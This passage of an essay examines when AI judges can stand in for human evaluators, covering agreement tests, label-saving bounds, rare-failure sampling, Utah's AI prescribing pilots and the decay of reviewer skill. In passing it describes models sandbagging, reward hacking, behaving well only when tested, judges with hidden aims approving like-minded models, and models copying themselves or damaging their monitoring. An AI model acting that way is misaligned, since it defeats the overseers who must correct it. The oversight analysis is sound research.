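2. Work out a, the share of messages on which the AI scored at least as high as Priya, and b, the share on which she scored at least as high as the AI. Ties count toward both.
3. The AI beats Priya if the data show, at the usual level of statistical significance, that a > b − ε. The number ε is an allowance for the AI's being cheaper and quicker.
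4. Do the same for Tom and Lena, with a correction for running several tests. The AI passes if it beats at least half of the nurses, which here means two of them.

If ε is 0.1, the AI can beat Priya with a = 0.88 and b = 0.93, given enough messages to rule out luck. Choosing ε therefore means deciding how much accuracy to give up to save money. Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter pass mark where the stakes are high.

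They tried six models and four ways of prompting them on ten datasets, some labeled by crowd workers and others by experts. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with some prompt. That is encouraging, but with up to 24 combinations to choose from, a few may have passed by luck. Anyone who picks a judge this way should test it again on new items.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the procedure for the many projects in which no single group of people labels every item. It repeatedly draws a sample of items, takes several human labels for each, and replaces one with the AI's. If the mixed panels agree among themselves about as well as the all-human panels, the AI can take a person's place. About 100 items are often enough for the test.

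Both tests measure how closely the AI agrees with the group. If all three nurses learned to treat chest pain in young women as not urgent, an AI scores higher for repeating that mistake than for correcting it. Calderon and colleagues accept this because they assume that nobody has verified answers, so the group's labels must be used instead. That may be reasonable for sorting messages when the nurses are good, but it is much less reasonable for alignment, where the failures that matter most are the ones everyone overlooks.

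Passing the test also shows only that the AI could replace one nurse. If the clinic replaced all three with copies of the same AI, it would get the same opinion three times, and the test wouldn't have measured how much worse the clinic's decisions would be as a result.

### Correcting many verdicts with a few

People needn't choose between grading everything and grading nothing. They can let an AI judge grade every case, have experts grade a random sample, and use the sample to correct the AI's average:

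estimate = AI's average over all cases + (experts' average − AI's average) on the sample

Suppose the AI approves 92% of 100,000 answers. On a sample of 1,000 of them, it approves 91% and the experts approve 87%. The AI's approval rate on the sample is four percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 100,000 answers is 88%.

If the sample is random and the experts are right, this estimate is correct on average however bad the AI judge is. A bad judge makes it less precise, though. Let r be the correlation between the AI's verdicts and the correct ones. If experts working alone would need n labels to reach a given precision, then with unlimited free AI verdicts they need

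n × (1 − r²)

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method using random samples of pass-or-fail verdicts can do better. Their main theorem is that r² is at most one half when the judge is right at least half the time but wrong at least as often as the model under evaluation fails. In that case, an evaluation that needed 10,000 expert labels still needs at least 5,000, however many verdicts the AI judge supplies.

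One can see why by counting alarms. Suppose the model fails on 200 of 10,000 tasks, and the judge gives 200 wrong verdicts. If it catches c of the failures, it misses 200 − c, and those misses are some of its 200 errors. The remaining c errors must be false alarms. So it raises c true alarms and c false ones, and however many failures it catches, half of its alarms are false. A judge that makes more errors than this has an even larger share of false alarms. Now write F for the share of tasks the model fails, G for the share the judge flags, A for the share of flags that are correct, and C for the share of failures that it flags. Then

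r² = (A − F)/(1 − F) × (C − G)/(1 − G)

If a judge's flags have any value, both fractions lie between 0 and 1. The first is at most A, and A is at most one half, so r² is also at most one half.

The actual saving is usually smaller. If the judge in this example is 98% accurate and catches 150 of the 200 failures, r² is about 0.36, and the experts still need about 6,400 labels. When Dorner and colleagues tested real models on two well-known benchmarks, the saving stayed below half except when strong models judged weaker ones.

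The condition in the theorem sounds mild, but it is severe for alignment, because it compares the judge's error rate with the model's *failure* rate. If a model misbehaves in one run in a thousand, a judge has to be more than 99.9% accurate to escape the limit, and the better models behave, the more accurate their judges have to be. Take the auditor from the earlier sandbagging example, which caught 80% of the guilty runs and wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent ones. With sandbagging in 1% of runs, it would reduce the 10,000 labels only to about 9,000. (The earlier estimate needed no labels only because it took those error rates as known.)

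The theorem's limit can sometimes be avoided. A judge that errs a tenth as often as the model it evaluates could, at best, cut the number of labels needed from 10,000 to 500. Such accuracy is possible where judging is much easier than doing the task, as when a program only has to confirm that a database is unchanged, or where there is enough data to train a specialized judge. Experts might also check a larger share of flagged cases than of others. Dorner and colleagues tried dividing cases into groups and correcting each group separately, but for the strongest models this rarely saved more than half the labels.

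The theorem gives human labels no special status. It concerns a shortage of correct answers, whatever their source, and Dorner and colleagues point out that it applies equally to crowd workers. If crowd workers are wrong more often than the model being evaluated, their labels also reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half.

### Ruling out a rare failure

For some categories a good average isn't enough, because a single missed case could be a disaster. If a judge errs with probability p on each case, the chance that n independent checked cases turn up no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below p, someone has to check enough cases to bring that chance down to 5%:

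n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that an AI judge's error rate is below 0.1% requires 2,995 test cases with no errors, or about 4,700 with one error. Showing that the rate is below one in a million requires about three million cases with no errors.

If the judge's job is to catch sabotage, the 3,000 cases must also all be cases of sabotage, because runs without it can't show how often the judge misses it. If sabotage occurs in one run in a thousand, experts who drew runs at random would have to read about three million to find that many cases. METR's collection of agent transcripts had 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking. A judge that caught all 103 could still have a miss rate of almost 3%.

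It is hard to produce many independent test cases. A developer who writes ten scenarios and has a model produce 300 variations of each will have 3,000 transcripts. But if the judge handles all versions of a scenario alike, those transcripts provide only as much evidence as ten independent cases.

If the system can tell tests from real use, the bound doesn't apply to real use, because it covers only the conditions the cases came from. A model that behaves well whenever a case looks like a test will pass 3,000 tests as easily as 30, and so will a judge that is honest only when a case looks like one whose answer someone knows. It is better to check a random sample of real work afterwards, as long as the system can't tell which cases people will check. But nobody planted the right answers in real work, so someone has to be able to work them out.

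### When people are not the better judges

People can check whether an AI judge is right without being better judges themselves, as long as they already know the answer. The simplest way to ensure this is to plant a flaw. A programmer can add a subtle fault to a sound program and give both versions to the AI. She knows where the fault is because she put it there, though she might never have found it in someone else's code. But people can plant only the flaws they think of, and these may be easier to find than natural ones. Wen and colleagues' probe caught planted faults but not natural ones.

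Developers can do the same with whole models. Suppose they train twenty copies of a model, ten with a hidden aim such as steering customers toward one supplier, and tell an AI judge to find the ten. The chance of guessing all ten correctly is 1 in 184,756, so a perfect score would be excellent evidence that the judge can find aims of that sort. It would still be weak evidence about how often the judge fails, because by the formula above, a judge that catches ten out of ten might miss about a quarter of such models in the long run.

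A judge with a hidden aim of its own would be a worse problem. It could expose every altered model in the test and later approve only the systems that share its aim. To test for this, the developers would have to plant that aim in a model, but they don't know what it is.

Later outcomes can test a judge without anyone having to invent test cases. If a judge predicts that a forecast will come true or that a repaired program will run for a month without crashing, people only have to wait. But a verdict often prevents the outcome that would have tested it. When a judge calls a model dangerous and the developer scraps it, nobody learns whether the judge was right. Parole boards have the same difficulty, since a prisoner who stays in prison can't show that he would have stayed out of trouble. Approvals do get tested, but the worst alignment failures could come years later, or do so much damage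 that learning of the mistake would be little use.

Another method uses experts to check an AI judge that non-experts rely on. It is called sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between that of the non-experts and the experts. For example, people with no medical training could use an AI judge to pick out the bad advice in a set of medical answers, and doctors could then grade the same answers. If people do nearly as well as the doctors with the AI and much worse without it, the AI can help people judge beyond their own knowledge. Researchers would still have to assume that this carries over to systems that no expert understands. Alignment also lacks experts who reliably know the answers, and safety researchers didn't always agree even about the research proposals in TASTE.

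An AI judge that can tell when it is being tested could do well on planted flaws, altered models and expert checks and still be untrustworthy in real use. Outcomes in real use are harder to fake than results on these tests, which is a reason to hand over a category gradually, starting with cases where mistakes show up soon and people can correct them.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah has been trying such a gradual handover with AI prescriptions. In 2024 it created an office that can relax a state rule for one company and one product for a limited time, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The office's director, Zach Boyd, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that the lines between who does what in medicine are "kind of sacred", but that his department draws and redraws such lines all the time.

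In October 2026 a company called Nolla Health announced a pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. An adult fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles, and the AI chooses from a list of approved treatments that go on the skin. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages:

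- **First 100 patients:** two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
- **Up to 500 patients:** the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- **After that:** a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a person.

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval. (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the reviews a little differently, with one physician at the first stage, daily reviews at the second and weekly samples at the third.)

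Meeting these thresholds proves less than it might seem to. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate of such events could still be almost 3%, and with 500 patients it could still be about 0.6%. This is probably good enough for a skin cream, because serious harm is unlikely to begin with and the patient can stop using it, but it would not be good enough for a heart drug.

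ASCO AI in Oncology reports the company's claim that clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. As in any agreement study, some of that agreement may be deference if the clinicians saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view. Tracking whether patients' acne clears up would provide better evidence and take a few months.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy writes in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that tools advance "on evidence, not on schedule", and that a tool that misses a benchmark stops advancing. The office demands more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. It has kept controlled substances out of every prescribing pilot so far, but it writes that nothing is excluded forever. This policy is close to the full-delegation view, at least for medical judgments.

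Its earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, shows how hard it can be to get the stages right. Physicians were to review the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy received them, the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. According to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the pilot was still in its first phase after about three months. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the system. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot on April 20, 2026.

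The office has since tightened the rule for leaving the first phase, from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 within each group of medications. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals that were mostly for blood-pressure tablets would be poor evidence about antidepressants. The office also removed two drugs from the list, one for irregular heartbeat. Anyone who hands over a category likewise has to decide how wide it is, and a good record on easy cases can hide a lack of evidence on hard ones.

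Even at the last stage, each prescription goes out under the name and license of a physician, who may never have looked at it. In that case the AI decides, while the physician supplies the authority and answers for the result. No agreement rate can settle whether the state may permit this. ASCO AI in Oncology quotes the law professor Sara Gerke, who notes that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

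A developer could copy these stages for alignment verdicts. People would first decide every case themselves, either with the AI's verdict in front of them or, preferably, before seeing it. Later they would review all of the AI's decisions, and finally only a sample. But the second stage works only if reviewers catch errors in time to correct them. A patient given the wrong cream can throw it away, but a misaligned model might have copied itself or damaged its own monitoring before anyone reviewed the verdict that released it. Unlike acne, a model might also learn to hide the problem when it is being observed. The stages therefore suit verdicts with reversible consequences, such as whether to let a paused session continue, much better than the decision to release a powerful new model.

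### Conditions for taking a category back

People who hand over a category should write down in advance what would make them take it back, because an organization that depends on a machine will always have some reason to keep using it for another month. Utah's pilots have a useful default, which is that they end unless somebody decides to continue them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla Health lasts twelve months. The office can also end a pilot at any time, and the old rule then applies again.

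The most obvious condition for suspending an AI is a rise in errors, but small samples are slow to reveal one. Suppose an AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and a physician checks 100 of them. The usual error rate is 2%, and the clinic will suspend the AI if the physician finds five or more errors in a month. At the usual rate, there is about a 5% chance of a false alarm each month. If the rate rises to 5%, the physician has a 56% chance of finding enough errors to suspend the AI in the first month, and about a 92% chance within three. In those three months the AI would issue about 150 wrong prescriptions. Checking more prescriptions or lowering the threshold would catch the change sooner, but the first takes more work and the second causes more false alarms.

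Some changes should send a category back to an earlier stage even if no error has appeared. If the developer retrains the judge, the old record is about a different judge. If the judge starts receiving a new kind of case, the record may not cover it. If developers start training their systems against the judge's verdicts, agreement measured beforehand may collapse, as it did when simulated search teams re-sorted their results using UMBRELA's grades.

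It also matters who watches for these changes. Neither a company that earns money from every prescription nor an AI judge should be the only source of information about its own errors. Utah's office says it verifies the key figures that companies report, and it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by passing fewer cases to physicians. For an AI judge of alignment, the equivalent would be a separate group that could read the raw records and suspend the judge. The power to suspend it would be of little use unless someone else could still do its work.

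### Six categories compared

The evidence that would justify a handover differs widely between categories. In each of these six, evidence could show that an AI judge is accurate enough for the factual part of the question, but people would still have something to decide.

| Category | Evidence that would suffice | Evidence that exists | What no evidence could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this page relevant to the search? | Grades that match real searchers' own labels, even for search engines tuned to score well with the judge | GPT-4 matched searchers better than human labelers did, but UMBRELA agreed much less with people once simulated teams used its grades | What should count as relevant |
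| Is this proof valid? | Acceptance by several independent proof checkers | Lean proofs that have passed such checks, including the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Which theorems are worth proving |
| Should this patient get this acne cream? | Good results in thousands of patients, and blind expert review of disagreements | The company's figure of more than 96% agreement, and a pilot due to run until October 2027 | How many wrong prescriptions to accept, and whether the patient consents |
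| Did this agent break its rules? | For a miss rate below 0.1%, about 3,000 independent, natural cases of misconduct without a miss | At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best judges caught nearly all reward hacking and around 80% of sandbagging, but the sandbagging was prompted | What the rules should be |
| Is this model aligned with its target? | Correct verdicts on many altered models and on models whose faults emerged later, from a judge unable to tell tests from real use | Tests on particular faults, such as deception in small open models | The choice of target, and how much risk to accept |
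| What does this person want? | Forecasts that match her later choices without having influenced them | A simple agent matched 75% of people's resuscitation choices, and simulations based on interviews matched about 69% of survey answers | What she resolves to do, and whom she appoints to act for her |

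## Loss of human skill and whether a handover can be undone

To undo a handover, someone needs the authority to give the work back to people, and those people need to be able to do it. Utah's AI office can end an AI prescribing pilot at any time, and the state's doctors would then treat acne as they did before, because the pilots are new and the doctors haven't forgotten how. After twenty years of AI prescriptions, the office might have the same legal power, but far fewer doctors might be able to take over.

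### How a human check wears out

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about the people who run automated plants and fly automated aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave operators to watch the system and take over when it fails. But operators who only watch get no practice. Their control becomes clumsy, and they find it harder to recall what they know about the process because they seldom use it. When they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual despite being out of practice.

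A handover to AI judges could have a similar effect:

1. The AI decides most cases, so people judge fewer of them.
2. People who used to judge well get rusty.
3. Employers train fewer new people, since there is less for them to do.
4. The remaining people catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, and more of their own objections turn out to be wrong.
5. Managers see that the AI usually wins disputes and let it decide more cases.

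The last step leads back to the first, and the case for deferring to the AI gets stronger with each cycle, even if the AI never improves.

Watching is also difficult in itself. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people couldn't pay proper attention to a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. (At one plant she knew of, the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.)

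A company installs an automatic system because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies her argument to people who oversee AI agents. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that a more accurate AI makes errors less often, and that inspectors are especially likely to miss rare problems. So people may catch a smaller share of an AI's mistakes as it improves, even if they have lost none of their skill.

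### Doctors and pilots without their machines

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that had begun using AI to point out adenomas. The centers used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

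The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex didn't remove the fall.

The patients may have differed in other ways, though. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations almost doubled. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also notes that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking, and that the average number of adenomas per examination didn't fall significantly. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they found before the AI was introduced.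 The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, although the difference could be chance.

Three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. If so, they might recover quickly once AI was no longer available.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to this. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They found polyps at least 5 millimeters across in 29.7% of patients before using AI and 30.0% after they stopped. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate fell from 28.3% to 27.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the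 less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest decline.

Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found no decline in their detection without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. So at present it is more plausible that doctors temporarily pay less attention when working without AI than that they permanently lose the skill.

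Pilots have long used automation. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. In simulator tests by Casner and colleagues, pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to keep human judges in reserve, since judging is almost entirely thinking. But these studies don't prove that automation caused the loss, because pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do it more often.

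### People who evaluate

Finding an adenoma takes manual skill as well as judgment. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested judgment more directly in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether headlines with pictures were real or fake. They first judged four items alone, then discussed them with a chatbot, then judged new ones alone.

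Discussing an item with the chatbot raised participants' accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But their accuracy on the new items that followed fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last, almost entirely because they accepted more fakes as real. The same kind of mistake would be serious for a person checking an AI judge, because her job is to notice the bad cases.

The study doesn't show a lasting loss, though. Accuracy at the start of a session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be chance. People seem to have largely recovered between sessions, so they may have been tired or have briefly got used to relying on the chatbot. The study also had no group that worked without AI throughout, as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out, so even the larger fall may have had another cause.

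Interviews with recruiters suggest a further kind of loss. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), one recruiter said his team had used an AI-generated rubric to evaluate candidates without reviewing it, and had ended up with inappropriate rankings. The team had let the AI write the standard as well as help apply it, apparently without meaning to hand over that much. An interview can't measure how much skill anyone has lost.

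### Skills that people never acquire

When someone loses a skill, her test scores fall and somebody may notice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which concerns medical training, describes this loss as visible and, in principle, simple to treat by restoring practice. But a person who never learned the skill has no earlier score to compare with. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations couldn't be expected to have.

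In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person would most need to check an AI's work. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

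How people used the assistant seems to have affected how much they learned. Seven participants asked it only about concepts and averaged 65% on the quiz, while four who left all the coding to it averaged 39%. The groups are tiny, and better programmers may have been more likely to ask about concepts. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would have learned over a year on the job.

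AI can help beginners too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better working independently, although the study followed only six doctors. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) argues that two programmers can produce the same work with AI while one learns and the other avoids learning, and that tests without AI can help tell them apart.

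If too few people learn a skill, the shortage may not show for years, because experienced people are still working. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) observes that the data that companies collect on AI adoption record the use of existing skills much more readily than the formation of new ones. A fall in the number of students taking computing degrees might give an earlier warning, since some of today's students could be checking AI systems in the 2040s. It would be a weak sign, because a degree isn't the same as the ability to judge, and people can learn to program without one.

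### An illustration of the point of no detection

A simple model shows how people could lose the ability to notice that an AI judge is failing. Its numbers are invented and don't describe any real profession.

Let S_t be the reviewers' skill in year t, where 1 is the skill of people who judge every case. Each year they lose a fixed fraction d of their skill and regain some through practice, in proportion to the share h of cases they still judge:

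S_{t+1} = (1 − d)S_t + dh

If they judge every case, their skill stays at 1. If they judge a tenth of the cases, it sinks toward 0.1.

Suppose d is 0.2. An AI decides 4,000 yes-or-no cases a month, and people independently judge a random 400 of them. A reviewer is right with probability a = 0.5 + 0.45S, so she is 95% accurate at full skill and would be guessing with none. If the AI is wrong with probability e, and its errors are independent of hers, they disagree with probability

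ea + (1 − e)(1 − a)

Suppose an AI is wrong in 2% of cases at first, and that rate later rises to 10%. The reviewers might not notice, because nobody gives them the right answers and they can only count disagreements.

| Years since the handover | Reviewers' accuracy | Disagreements a month if the AI is wrong 2% of the time | Disagreements a month if it is wrong 10% of the time | Typical chance variation |
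|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 27 | 56 | 5 |
| 3 | 75% | 103 | 119 | 9 |
| 5 | 68% | 132 | 143 | 9 |

At the start, a failing AI causes 29 extra disagreements a month, far more than chance would. After three years it causes only 16, which chance alone could produce. If reviewers need a gap of at least twice the chance variation to notice the failure, they can no longer notice it once their skill drops below about 0.6, during the third year. Waiting for more data would help for a while, but once their skill had settled at 0.1, even a year of cases wouldn't be enough.

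The disputes would also be a misleading guide to whom to trust. At the start, the AI is right in 72% of its disagreements with reviewers. After three years it is right in 94%, though it hasn't improved. If it then begins to fail, it is still right in 75%, more than at the start, when it was working properly and the reviewers were at their best.

The reviewers would have to keep judging about 36% of cases to remain able to notice the failure indefinitely. If they took back every case after five years, they would need about eight more years to regain 90% of their original skill. So the handover can be undone in this model, but the AI might do a lot of damage in the meantime.

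Real skills needn't behave like this. A few well-chosen cases might give as much practice as hundreds of routine ones, and nobody knows how fast people forget how to judge alignment. Gan and Gan build a more detailed model in which an organization chooses how much practice to pay for. In their example, an organization with an excellent automatic checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, so it stops paying for routine practice. When the checker first fails, the organization catches 21.5%. An organization with a weaker checker catches 86.8% while the checker works and keeps enough skill to catch 75.0% when it fails. Rebuilding starts at once, and the gap shrinks to six points within ten periods.

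An irreversible loss would require something more, such as a tipping point. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, find one in a model of human reasoning and knowledge. Under some conditions, a small further weakening of the link between reasoning and learning removes the stable state in which people keep both their reasoning and their knowledge. They describe irreversible decline caused by AI as a hypothesis, which seems right given how little long-term evidence there is.

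### Skilled reviewers who share the AI's mistakes

The illustration assumes that people's errors are independent of the AI's. People who learned their standards from the AI could be highly skilled and still be poor at catching its errors.

Suppose the reviewers have kept their skill and are 95% accurate when the AI is right. But because they learned from its past verdicts, they make the same mistake 80% of the time when it is wrong. They would disagree with a sound AI in about 21 of 400 cases and with a failing one in about 26. That difference is about as large as chance variation, so they would miss the failure. Their agreement with the AI, about 94%, would also make them look like excellent reviewers.

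There are some signs that working with AI makes people more like it. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes work by Fügener and colleagues in which people working with AI unknowingly lost the knowledge they had that the AI lacked. Such knowledge is useful in reviewing. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed comments on 82 papers from *Nature* journals. The AI reviewers' comments compared well with those of the best human reviewers, but overlapped with one another far more than the human reviewers' comments did. If young scientists learned to review by studying the AI's comments, human reviews might become just as alike.

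More practice wouldn't fix this if the AI also marked the exercises, because people would learn to apply the AI's standard, including its mistakes.

### Skills people restored and skills nobody misses

The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation, finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to make it unnecessary. It brought the subject back in 2015 because an enemy might jam or hack the satellite signals. The skill was fairly easy to restore because textbooks explained it, other sailors still practiced it, and students could check their answers against GPS. Relearning how to judge whether an AI is aligned could be harder, because people might have only the verdicts of the AI they had come to doubt to learn from and check their answers against.

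Most lost skills never need restoring. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) mentions grinding grain, calculating with logarithm tables and navigating by the stars as things most people no longer do. Few people would want children to spend a year on logarithm tables in case every calculator failed. Calculators are cheap, and anyone who doubts one can check it against another. A human skill is worth preserving if the machine might fail badly and nothing else could take over or reveal the failure.

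Keeping people in practice costs money. In Gan and Gan's example, an organization with the best checker would have to spend about 15% more than under its cheapest plan to be sure of catching at least half of all errors whenever the checker failed. Practicing without AI can also leave patients worse off. With AI, the less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of patients, compared with 31.9% before. If the AI accounted for the difference, about eight in every hundred patients they examined without it for practice would go home with a polyp it would have helped them find.

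Judging has an advantage over colonoscopy here, because a person can judge a case for practice without deciding it. The AI's verdict can take effect while hers goes into a file for comparison. A category can therefore pass to AI judges completely while people stay in practice, provided someone pays them to do it. (They might not try very hard if they know that their verdicts don't count.)

### Keeping people able to judge

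Some industries already require practice. Under US rules that Gan and Gan describe, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. Operators also take an annual test. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Developers could likewise reserve a sample of alignment cases for people to judge. The sample should contain many hard cases, because a reviewer who sees only harmless transcripts doesn't practice finding problems.

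Reviewers should write down their verdict before they see the AI's, because otherwise they may mostly practice agreeing with it. This is slower than approving a verdict the AI has already explained.

Drills with planted errors give people feedback they can learn from, because the right answers are known. They can also show how weak a human check is. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors, and only 55% of the largest ones. They also wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

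Bainbridge warned against making the working system fail on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. Drills are therefore better kept separate from real work. She also pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Operators can still practice general ways of investigating a problem, which seems the best available preparation for a kind of misalignment that nobody has seen.

Training that starts after a failure comes too late for the first decisions. Gan and Gan calculate that if new training takes four periods to become effective and people lose 10% of their skill each period, an organization must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 times the skill it needs. In an emergency, reviewers can lower their threshold for raising an alarm. In the example where detection dropped to 21.5%, accepting false alarms on 20% of sound cases, up from 5%, raised detection to 50.6%. Accepting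 more false alarms might be sensible for a few weeks if stopping a sound system does little harm.

None of this restores independence by itself. To restore it, some reviewers need to learn their standards from other people and from the outcomes of real cases, and take their examinations without AI. An unrelated AI model or a physical measurement might also provide an outside check, which would reduce reliance on the reviewers.

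### Caution in every category

The danger of losing a skill doesn't show that people must make the final decision. If their verdicts served only as evidence, and the AI judge is good enough, people can lose the ability to judge without losing anything their verdicts were for. The danger is that people may be wrong about how good the AI is, and this applies to eye disease and computer security as much as to alignment. People can also guard against this danger by practicing on cases that the AI decides.

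The harder a handover is to undo, the stronger the evidence for the AI judge's reliability should be. A developer that is 99% sure of the judge might reasonably rely on it if people could take over again within a month. The same 1% risk may be unacceptable if recovery would take eight years, or if the judge could approve a dangerous model in the meantime. This is a good reason to hand over alignment verdicts gradually and keep several independent checks, but it weakens as the judge and the other ways of catching its mistakes improve.

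The argument changes if people lose the ability to know or form their own wants. Suppose a woman lets an assistant choose her job, her home and her vote for so many years that she can no longer make up her mind about anything important. A perfect judge might still tell her which inclinations she has. But some preferences form only when a person thinks about a question, and if she never does, there may be no preference for the judge to find. The judge also cannot make her resolutions for her. She could still approve whatever the assistant suggested, but she could no longer decide whether it should keep acting for her, so she would have only a formal power to dismiss it.

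Yao makes a similar argument about setting goals, and counts the ability to set them among the capacities that people need even if AI performs every task flawlessly. Yao stipulates that the AI has no rightful authority over purposes, so the argument can't prove that people must keep that authority. But it does explain why losing the ability to set goals would be worse than forgetting how to use logarithm tables. It is an open question whether using AI makes people lose this ability, because the studies of doctors, pilots and programmers measured how well they pursued a goal that was already set.
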